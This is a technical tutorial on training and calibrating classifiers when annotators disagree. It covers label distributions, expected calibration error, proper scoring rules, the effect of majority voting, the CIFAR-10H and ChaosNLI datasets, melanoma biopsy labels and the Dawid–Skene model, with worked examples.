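# Ambiguous labels in supervised learning: training and calibrating classifiers with label distributions

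## Ambiguous labels, label distributions and calibration: the basic ideas

In supervised learning, a program learns to label new inputs from examples that people have already labelled. A classifier is such a program for tasks with a fixed list of classes. It takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and returns a probability for each class. In many tasks, some inputs have no single correct label. Careful readers disagree about whether a remark is rude, and dermatologists disagree about the same lesion. The usual set-up nevertheless assumes that every input has one correct label, so that when two annotators (the people who do the labelling) disagree, one of them must have made a mistake.

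Suppose ten qualified readers label an online comment, and six call it civil, three rude and one threatening. Most datasets keep a single label per input, typically the majority vote, as Singh and Pakrashi (2026) note in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* Such a dataset would record this comment as "civil" and discard the other four labels. The record would then be identical to that of a comment that all ten readers found civil. It would also be identical to that of a comment with six votes for civil and four for threatening, which a moderator would presumably want to handle quite differently.

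### From votes to distributions

The label distribution of an input x, written π(x), gives the probability that a randomly chosen qualified annotator would choose each label. We can't observe π(x) directly, but we can estimate it from a dataset's vote fractions, the shares of the collected annotations that went to each label, much as a poll estimates the views of an electorate. This estimate assumes that annotators choose their labels independently and all from the same distribution, as *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) states. Ten votes give only a rough estimate, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the comment's label distribution is exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for civil, rude and threatening.

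The voted label is the single label that most annotators chose, here "civil". As a distribution, it is the one-hot label (1, 0, 0), which puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on the others. A soft label is a training or calibration target that spreads probability over several classes, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A sampled label is drawn at random from the label distribution or from the collected annotations, so for this comment it is "civil" six times in ten and "threatening" once in ten. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, call the sampled label the "true label", even though it can change from draw to draw.

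On the classifier's side, a neural network first computes one unrestricted number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for the comment are 2.77, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 16, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the classifier's forecast is q = (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). It ranks the three labels correctly but puts too much probability on "civil".

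### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them, to borrow an example from Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*. For classifiers the most common definition looks only at the predicted class ŷ, the one with the highest probability, and at that highest probability, which researchers call the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition in this form, where Y is the label that counts as correct:

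P(ŷ = Y | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Y can stand for either the voted label or a sampled label. Predicting "civil" for the comment is correct if Y is the voted label, but correct only six times in ten if Y is a sampled label. Calling a classifier calibrated therefore means little without specifying the kind of label. According to Tao and colleagues, virtually all existing work on calibration uses the voted label.

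No finite dataset contains enough predictions at one exact confidence to check the condition directly. The usual workaround is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin Bₘ weighted by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − average confidence(Bₘ)|

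Ten predictions are grouped by confidence into bins 0.2 wide. Four have confidences of 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75. The other six have confidences of 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16. Most of it comes from the upper bin, where the classifier is overconfident. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all ten predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.82 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.12. It drops because the slight underconfidence of the lower group cancels part of the overconfidence of the upper group.

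A classifier with a low ECE can also be useless. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero, although it cannot tell which pictures show cats. ECE also ignores every class below the top one. It treats the forecasts (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as the same, although only the second gives "threatening", the third class, a nonzero probability. Two stricter definitions address this. Class-wise calibration checks each class separately, so among all comments with a forecast of 0.1 for "threatening", one in ten should carry that label. Multi-class calibration requires the frequencies of all the labels to match the forecast among inputs that share the same full forecast. Neither definition fixes a deeper problem with measuring calibration against labels chosen by vote. In a test by Baan and colleagues,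 a predictor that reproduced the human vote fractions exactly had an ECE of 0.25 against such labels.

### Comparing whole distributions

The alternative is to compare the forecast q directly with the label distribution π, which requires a few quantities from information theory and statistics.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is: H(π) = −Σₖ πₖ log πₖ. It is zero when all annotators agree and highest when they split evenly across the classes. For the comment, it is 0.898 with natural logarithms, where the maximum for three classes is log 3 = 1.099. With base-2 logarithms it is 1.295. Papers differ in which base they use, so an entropy figure is ambiguous unless the base is given. Singh and Pakrashi avoid this problem by dividing by the maximum, which would give the comment an entropy of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

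The cross-entropy of the forecast q against π is −Σₖ πₖ log qₖ, which is 1.003 for q = (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). When the target is one-hot, this reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the stored label. If that label is "civil", the result is −log 0.8 = 0.223. This single-label version is called log loss or negative log-likelihood in machine learning, and cross-entropy against π is the average log loss over labels sampled from π.

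The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ πₖ log(πₖ / qₖ), is the part of the cross-entropy due to the classifier's error. Here it is 0.105, the cross-entropy of 1.003 minus the entropy of 0.898. The entropy of the annotators' answers does not depend on the classifier, so lowering the cross-entropy against π lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Tao and colleagues use this fact when they fit classifiers to label distributions. Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence (to 0.092 here), so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

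Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σₖ |πₖ − qₖ|, which for the comment is ½ × (0.2 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.2. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Here that event is "civil", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6.

Like log loss, the Brier score uses single labels, but it sums squared differences: Σₖ (qₖ − oₖ)², where o is the observed label in one-hot form. If the observed label is "civil", the forecast q scores 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.065. Its average score over all ten readers, including the four who chose other labels, is 0.605.

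We use log loss and the Brier score because both are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Higher scores are better in that paper, but most recent work reverses the sign and treats the score as a loss, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). For the comment, the expected Brier score is 0.54 for the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 0.605 for q and 0.80 for the fully confident (1, 0, 0). The confident forecast has infinite expected log loss because it gives probability zero to labels that do occur.

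Some losses that look reasonable fail this test. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include absolute loss as a standard example. This is the absolute difference between the forecast probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. If the comment can only be "civil" or "not civil", and the true probability of "civil" is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected absolute loss of 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.40. Training on absolute loss would therefore push a classifier towards false certainty. Even a strictly proper loss favours the distribution of the labels used in training, so if the only label used is the voted one, "civil", log loss is lowest at (1, 0, 0).

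### Spread in the labels and ignorance of the spread

A classifier might give "civil" a probability of 0.6 because of aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or both. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can in principle remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast tossing a coin with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word in a dictionary.

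With ambiguous labels, the aleatoric part is the disagreement among annotators, and the epistemic part is whatever the model has failed to learn about that disagreement. A classifier that had learned the comment's label distribution perfectly would have no epistemic uncertainty left about it, and it still could not predict what the next reader will answer. The distinction shows up when one trains several networks on the same task, an arrangement known as an ensemble. Suppose that ten networks all output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Now suppose instead that six are certain of "civil", three of "rude" and one of "threatening". The average forecast is the same in both cases. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the first situation to several doctors who all find a case too unclear to diagnose, and the second to doctors who offer contradictory diagnoses. A single probability vector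 cannot separate the two. That is one motive for methods that return something richer, such as a set of candidate distributions. (Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one, is a different kind of richer output.)

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the data have one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, readers who disagree about a comment shown alone might agree if they saw the whole conversation. Authors also use the terms differently. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) applies "epistemic" to annotator disagreement, which most authors would call aleatoric. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) reviewed the popular definitions and found that some directly contradict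 each other. For a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to "certainly yes" or "certainly no", one school puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum and another puts it near zero. The meanings used here are common and suit the problem: aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the labels, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that spread. Readers who follow a citation should check how that paper uses the terms.

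### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Research on label distributions needs inputs with many annotations each, and two datasets recur throughout this work.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, deer, ship and truck. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, for which people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk relabelled the 10,000 test images. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, since people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects. They collected 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per image and at least 47 for each. Each participant classified 200 images by clicking one of ten labels, whose positions were shuffled between participants. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and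 the researchers excluded the 14 of 2,571 participants who scored below 75% on these checks. The 50,000 training images still have one label each.

Singh and Pakrashi found that the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images, whereas eight image classifiers all chose the same class on 83.5%. But about fifty people labelled each image, and one careless click is enough to break unanimity, so probably far fewer than 64% of the images are meaningfully ambiguous.

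ChaosNLI is a language dataset whose main task is natural language inference. An annotator reads a context and a statement and decides whether, given the context, the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 context-statement pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. In one pair, the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, presumably because headphones can be silent. Another pair, about whether a person gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety", split the new annotators 50 to 50 between entailment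 and neutral.

The web page for the *Chaos NLI* dataset (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) gives an example of a stored label distribution. The sample record has 76 votes for entailment, 20 for neutral and 4 for contradiction, with the distribution (0.76, 0.20, 0.04) and an entropy of 0.951 bits. The old label, chosen by a vote of five annotators, was neutral.

Nie and colleagues restricted these pairs to ones on which exactly three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label, so results on them describe contested sentences, not everyday text. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which all five had agreed, the average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The dataset also has a third part, in which annotators choose which of two hypotheses better explains how one observation led to another. That part covers all 1,532 items of an existing development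 set, which were not selected for disagreement.

The researchers tested the annotators on separate examples where nearly everyone gives the same answer, because agreement with the majority could not measure quality in a dataset about disagreement. Candidates had to get all five examples right in an initial test before they could start, and about one in ten later items was a hidden test of the same kind. This screening makes carelessness a less likely explanation for a 50–50 split, though any single vote could still be careless.

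## What a calibrated classifier should output when annotators disagree

An output of "melanoma: 0.7" for a photograph of a skin lesion could mean three things. As a forecast of a sampled label, it means the next dermatologist to see the photograph has a 70% chance of calling it melanoma. As a forecast of a voted label, it means a panel of dermatologists has a 70% chance of voting for melanoma. As a forecast of a hidden fact, it means the lesion has a 70% chance of being melanoma, whatever anyone thinks of the photograph, and a biopsy would settle the matter.

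The correct forecast for the same photograph can differ depending on whether the classifier is predicting a sampled label, a voted label or a biopsy result. If 70% of qualified dermatologists would say melanoma, the forecast for a sampled label should be 0.7. A majority of a hundred dermatologists would almost certainly vote melanoma, so the forecast for the voted label should be close to 1. The forecast for the biopsy depends on how often lesions that look like this turn out to be melanomas. That might be 40% or 90%, and polling dermatologists can't determine the figure. The comment with the label distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has correct forecasts only for the sampled and voted labels, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy for rudeness.

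Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, had both votes and biopsy results for the same 804 photographs, half of them of melanomas and half of ordinary moles. About 21 dermatologists judged each photograph. The majority called 397 of the lesions melanomas, and 261 of those (66%) really were melanomas according to the biopsy. The majority called the other 407 moles, and 141 of those (35%) were melanomas. For a lesion with a majority for melanoma, then, a forecast of 1 is calibrated to the voted label and a forecast of 0.66 is calibrated to the biopsy. (These rates hold only for this sample. Doctors had biopsied every lesion in it, so easy cases were rare, and half were melanomas by design.)

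The researchers also trained neural networks on each kind of label. Networks trained on the votes matched 75.0% of the votes on new photographs but only 64.2% of the biopsy results. Networks trained on the biopsies matched 73.8% of the biopsy results and 64.5% of the votes. The photographs were the same, so the drop of about ten points comes entirely from scoring the networks against the other kind of label.

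### The forecast that minimises log loss

Training with log loss pushes a classifier towards one of these answers, and the stored labels determine which. Take a single input x, and let tₖ be the probability that its stored label is k. The expected log loss of a forecast q is −Σₖ tₖ log qₖ. To minimise it while keeping Σₖ qₖ = 1, add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each qₖ to zero:

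−tₖ / qₖ + λ = 0, so qₖ = tₖ / λ

Because q and t both sum to 1, λ = 1 and q = t. The loss is convex in q, so this is the minimum. A classifier that minimises expected log loss therefore outputs the distribution of whatever label it trains on, and we only need to work out t for each kind of target.

If the target t is the full label distribution π(x), the best forecast for the comment is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The best forecast is the same if the target is the vote fractions from a handful of annotators, because their expected value is π(x), even though they vary from one group of annotators to the next.

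Suppose instead that the dataset holds one sampled label per input. The expected log loss is then the cross-entropy against π(x), so the best forecast is again π(x). One annotator per input is therefore enough in principle, and Tao and colleagues use this fact to recalibrate classifiers without collecting label distributions. But the expectation is over all the labels that could be drawn, and each training comment comes with only one. A network large enough to memorise its training set can bring the training loss to zero by giving probability 1 to whichever label was drawn. It will approach π(x) only if it has to give similar comments similar forecasts, so that the draws average out.

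When the labels are biopsy results, tₖ is the share of lesions with this appearance that turn out to be of type k. It usually lies strictly between 0 and 1, even though each lesion has one true type, because a photograph doesn't show everything a biopsy shows.

### How voting sharpens the target

With voted labels, t gives each label's chance of winning the vote. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse the case of two classes. If a randomly chosen annotator picks a label with probability π, and an odd number m of annotators vote independently, that label wins with probability

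w = Σⱼ C(m, j) · πʲ · (1 − π)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summing over j from (m + 1)/2 to m

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j annotators out of m. For π = 0.7 and three annotators, the label wins with two votes or three, so w = 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.343 = 0.784. With five annotators it is 0.837.

| Chance that one annotator picks the label | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
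| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.9997 |

As m grows, w tends to 1 for any π above one half. The same thing happens with three classes. If three readers vote on the comment and a random choice breaks ties, the chances of winning are 0.684 for "civil", 0.252 for "rude" and 0.064 for "threatening". With five readers they are 0.747, 0.220 and 0.033. One reader in ten finds the comment threatening, so the five-reader vote gives "threatening" a third of its probability in the label distribution.

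Cheng and colleagues calculate how fast this sharpening increases with the number of annotators per input, m, in logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and a single logit that is a weighted sum of the input's features. If the annotators' answers follow such a model, a classifier trained on all of them recovers the right weights. If it trains on majority votes instead, the weights point in the right direction but are too large by a factor that grows like √m, so for large m, quadrupling the number of annotators roughly doubles the logits. The factor grows this way because the vote share of m annotators has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m) near an even split, so a fixed lean to one side equals √m times as many standard deviations as it would with one annotator.

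With two classes and a known number of voters m, one can undo the sharpening. For example, a forecast of 0.784 from three-person votes maps back to 0.7. But datasets often come without their vote sizes, and Cheng and colleagues prove that different underlying probabilities combined with different vote sizes can produce identical voted data. One cannot use the voted labels to tell these cases apart without also knowing the number of voters and how annotators' probabilities depend on the features. Even with that knowledge, the probability estimates get worse as m grows, because larger votes leave fewer inputs on which the outcome is in doubt.

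The theory matched the results of a small test on photographs of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. The dataset has 108 images with 39 labels each. As Cheng and colleagues increased the number of labels per image from 1 to 35, training on all the labels gave better-calibrated probabilities and fewer classification errors than training on the majority vote.

### The paradox of the perfect forecaster

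In a simple example, 100 comments all have the label distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a vote among ten readers labels each one "civil". One classifier gives "civil" a probability of 0.6 on every comment, and another gives it a probability of 1. Both predict "civil", and each puts all its predictions into one confidence bin, so its ECE is the gap between its accuracy and its confidence.

| Output for "civil" | Expected accuracy on sampled labels | ECE against sampled labels | Accuracy on voted labels | ECE against voted labels |
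|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

(The figures for sampled labels are for the average draw. In any one draw, the number of "civil" labels would typically miss 60 by about 5.)

The classifier that knows exactly how readers will respond looks badly miscalibrated against the votes, and the one that ignores 40% of them looks perfect. Baan and colleagues turn this into an argument against measuring calibration on voted labels. They start from a requirement that seems hard to deny: a classifier that outputs π(x) for every x should count as perfectly calibrated. They then imagine an oracle that outputs the vote fractions. It always predicts the winner, so its accuracy against the votes is 1, while its confidence is below 1 wherever anyone dissented. Its ECE is therefore the average share of annotators who disagreed with the majority. To bring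 that down, the oracle would have to misreport what people think. (Their test on ChaosNLI bears this out.)

The arithmetic of ECE is correct here, and someone who wants to forecast the majority vote should prefer the output of 1. The mistake is to calculate calibration against majority votes and then read the result as a measure of how people judge the input. Baan and colleagues conclude that ECE doesn't suit such data at all, while Tao and colleagues keep ECE but compute it against sampled labels. The table supports the second approach, since the output of 0.6 correctly gets a perfect score when the labels are sampled. But ECE against sampled labels also has a limitation.

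### Calibration is weaker than matching the distribution

Suppose every reader considers half the comments on a platform civil, and one reader in five considers each of the others civil. A randomly chosen reader then has a 0.6 chance of labeling a randomly chosen comment civil. A classifier that outputs 0.6 for every comment is therefore perfectly calibrated to labels sampled from individual readers, even though 0.6 is the wrong probability for every comment.

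Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, note that forecasting the frequency of each label given the value of any function h of the available information produces calibrated forecasts. They state this for methods that combine annotators' answers, but the reasoning also covers classifiers. Among inputs that receive the same forecast, the average label frequencies equal that forecast, which is all that calibration requires. If h is constant, the forecast is the base rate, the overall frequency of each label. If h keeps everything about the input, the forecast is π(x). Functions that keep only some of the input, such as whether a comment contains a swear word, give forecasts of intermediate coarseness.

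Matching the distribution is a stricter condition because q(x) = π(x) must hold for every input. Baan and colleagues propose this as the definition of calibration to human uncertainty. Under proper scoring rules, a forecast that meets this condition gets the best expected score. On the imaginary platform, the constant forecast and π(x) both have an ECE of zero, but the expected log loss is 0.673 for the constant forecast and 0.250 for π(x). The constant forecast's loss is 0.423 higher because it ignores the input.

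### Leaving a comment up or sending it to review

Suppose that leaving up a rude or threatening comment incurs a loss of 5 and sending any comment to a human reviewer incurs a loss of 1. With the label distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), leaving the comment up has an expected loss of 5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 2, so review is the better choice. The one-hot label (1, 0, 0) makes the expected loss of leaving it up appear to be 0, so the comment stays up.

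Review is the better choice whenever the combined probability of "rude" and "threatening" exceeds 1/5. Deriving a threshold from costs this way is standard, and Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, credit its theoretical foundations to a 2001 paper by Elkan. The threshold works only if the probabilities refer to the event that causes the cost. If the harm falls on the next person who reads the comment and finds it rude, that event is a sampled label.

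A classifier trained on majority votes can get this wrong because its output depends on the number of annotators. Suppose each annotator has a 0.6 probability of labeling a comment "civil" rather than "not civil". A classifier calibrated to the majority vote of 11 annotators outputs 0.753 for "civil", and the comment goes to review. With 17 annotators, the output is 0.801 and the comment stays up, even though each annotator is no more likely to label it "civil".

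Calibration alone doesn't guarantee good decisions either. On the platform where half the comments are civil to everyone, a platform using the constant forecast of 0.6 reviews every comment, at a loss of 1 each. With π(x), it leaves the civil half up at no loss and reviews the rest, for an average loss of 0.5 per comment.

Kang and Mussmann argue that both answers are reasonable when ten annotators divide 6–4 over a comment's toxicity, but that a classifier which contradicts all ten has plainly made a mistake. They therefore give each error a penalty equal to the absolute value of log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)), which is 0.34 for a 6–4 split and 2.40 for a 10–0 one. On a collection of 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier with an error rate of 5.3% received only 1.8% of the largest possible penalty, so most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators had disagreed about.

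That is reasonable when the only options are "toxic" and "not toxic" and the two errors are about equally bad. A 6–4 split then gives the two labels similar expected losses, so the choice between them matters little. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the example where the errors are weighted 5 and 1, because there a reviewer should see the 6–4 comment. Kang and Mussmann infer how much a decision matters from the votes alone, and they acknowledge that this assumes annotators agree more on important cases. They warn that low agreement may instead reflect whose views are missing from the annotator pool.

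### When the vote is the right target

Some institutions decide by vote. If a platform removes a comment whenever at least two of three moderators object, and each moderator has a 40% chance of objecting, the comment has a 35.2% chance of being removed. A classifier trained on majority votes of three moderators outputs 35.2%, while one that outputs π(x) gives 40%. Because the chance of removal depends on the number of voters, the training votes should be the same size as the real ones.

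Votes also work well when the user needs only the most likely label, not its probability. With two classes and annotators who vote independently, the vote favours the same label as π(x). In the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, if the classifier has the right formula for how annotators' probabilities depend on the features, the variance of the estimated decision boundary falls as 1/m when training uses all m labels per input, but only as 1/√m when it uses votes. Votes can be safer if the formula is wrong, because extra labels per input eventually stop helping the classifier that uses all of them, while the one trained on votes keeps improving at its slower rate. The classifier trained on votes then puts the boundary in the right place, although its probabilities are still too extreme.

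Majority voting is most justified when a question has one correct answer that most annotators know. Dissenting votes are then mistakes, and a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a clear photograph of a cat would only be reproducing an annotator's careless mistake. It is often hard to tell whether a given disagreement is of this kind.

### When the hidden fact is the right target

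A patient wants to know whether a lesion is cancer. Another dermatologist's opinion would matter only as evidence about that, and it can be poor evidence. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of neural network on skin images and found 823 images that all five got wrong. They showed 190 of these to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, along with 80 images that all the networks had got right. Where the dermatologists reached a majority, it matched the recorded diagnosis on 66.2% of the images the networks had got right and 29.6% of those they had got wrong. The 190 images included 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, and the majority recognised none of them.

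Choosing images on which networks contradict the recorded diagnosis also tends to select incorrect records. But Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the diagnosis for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those diagnoses, so the experts were probably mistaken about most of these lesions. Asking more experts would not help if they tend to make the same mistake, because their votes would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

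Vote fractions are also poor forecasts of a hidden fact when the annotators are good. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each of ten annotators independently gets it right with probability 0.7. If seven choose one answer and three the other, the odds in favour of the seven are (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of 0.97, well above the vote fraction of 0.7. Singer and colleagues found that across 39 datasets with reference answers, vote fractions had an average ECE of 12.0% and were too low on the whole. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each annotator errs and then combines the answers as above, had an average ECE of 13.6% and was too confident. A likely reason is that it treats errors as independent when people often make the same ones. Singer and colleagues improved both by rescaling the probabilities, but that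 requires some inputs with known answers.

Even a biopsy result depends on a pathologist's reading of a slide. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, had eight expert pathologists review tissue from 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and on 9.1% no diagnosis received five votes. They all agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue. The panel's diagnosis also differed from the hospital's original one in 14.9% of all cases. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite a similar result from three Spanish hospitals and argue that medical datasets should publish their individual annotations. A "biopsy-confirmed" label for an early melanoma may therefore be a label sampled from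 a different and better-informed group of annotators. It is still a much better guide to the disease than a vote on the photograph, but a classifier trained on such labels learns how often pathologists call a lesion a melanoma, which may differ in these cases from how often it is one.

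## Deciding whether disagreement is ambiguity or error

A 6–3–1 split on a comment can mean that readers understand it differently, or that four of them were not paying attention. The minority labels belong in the training target only in the first case. The votes alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so it helps to know why readers disagree.

### Sources of disagreement

Annotators may click at random to finish sooner, and even diligent ones make mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from natural language inference. The context says Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert the local people, and the statement says they helped to convert them. One annotator marked this as entailment because "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, so the annotator probably had another item in mind.

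Annotators also disagree when they lack information. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) discusses a dialogue about trains in which "it" could refer to an engine or to the boxcar attached to the engine. Several turns later, a speaker talks of filling it with oranges, which suggests that "it" is the boxcar, but an annotator who sees only the earlier sentence has to guess.

Annotation guidelines sometimes leave a question open. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) gives an example in which the context says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the statement says that her husband did. The label is contradiction if both sentences refer to the same Prime Minister, and neutral if the two men could have held the office at different times. The guidelines didn't say which to assume, and of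 the 100 ChaosNLI annotators, 24 chose entailment, 45 chose neutral and 31 chose contradiction.

Classes can overlap. Uma and colleagues use a collection of Twitter posts in which annotators mark each word's part of speech, and "social" can be read as either a noun or an adjective. Reading the post more carefully doesn't settle the choice, because both categories fit.

Finally, people interpret text differently and hold different values. Jiang and de Marneffe describe a speaker who complains that a place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough and that about 40,000 people squeezed into it. Three of five annotators labelled the statement that the place "doesn't hold many people" as entailment, and two labelled it as contradiction. For toxic language, *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites studies in which annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with their judgements.

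Some of this disagreement is resolvable, meaning that more care, more context or a clearer rule can remove it. Disagreement is irresolvable if it remains among attentive people who understand the task and have all the relevant information. Disagreement about whether 40,000 is "many" is probably irresolvable.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The classic statistical treatment attributes all disagreement to error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when the true answers are unknown. Its model gives each item i one hidden true label zᵢ, and a fraction pₖ of items have true label k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix θⱼ, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the true label is k.

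If we knew the true labels, we could count each annotator's errors. If we knew the confusion matrices, we could infer the true labels with Bayes' rule. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the probability of each true label for every item, usually the vote fractions.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts and estimate p and every θⱼ from them (the M-step).
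3. Recalculate the probabilities of the true labels from the new estimates (the E-step). The probability that zᵢ = k is proportional to pₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer.
4. Repeat the M-step and E-step until the estimates stop changing.

No round lowers the likelihood of the observed answers, though the algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an E-step with two labels, which we can call "rude" and "civil". Suppose 20% of comments are truly rude, and three annotators answer as follows.

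| Annotator | Says "rude" if truly rude | Says "rude" if truly civil | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | rude |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | rude |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | civil |

The score for "rude" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the score for "civil" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Although "rude" won the vote, dividing its score by the sum of the two gives it a probability of only 0.11, because rude comments are rare and annotator 3, who voted "civil", seldom misses one.

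In the next M-step, this comment counts as 0.11 of a rude comment and 0.89 of a civil one. Suppose annotator 1 labelled three other comments, with probabilities of being civil of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.06, and called only the first "civil". The new estimate of how often annotator 1 calls a civil comment "rude" is (0.89 + 0.10 + 0.06) / (0.89 + 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.06) = 0.525, up from 0.40, so annotator 1's "rude" votes on civil comments will now count for less.

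The model handles spam from annotators who ignore the comment well. If an annotator answers "rude" 90% of the time whatever the comment, that answer multiplies both scores by the same number and has no effect. A biased annotator with known habits can still be informative. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the model can't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

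When there is no single true label, the model's output can be far from the label distribution. Take the comment with six votes for "civil", three for "rude" and one for "threatening". Suppose the three labels are equally common and every reader is right 60% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two labels. Each vote then multiplies the odds of its label against either of the others by 3. "Civil" leads "rude" by three votes, so its odds against "rude" are 3³, or 27 to 1, and the model's output is (0.960, 0.036, 0.004). With 100 readers and the same proportions, the odds would be 3³⁰ to 1, roughly 200 trillion to one. Adding readers pushes the model's output towards certainty in one label, while the label distribution stays at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

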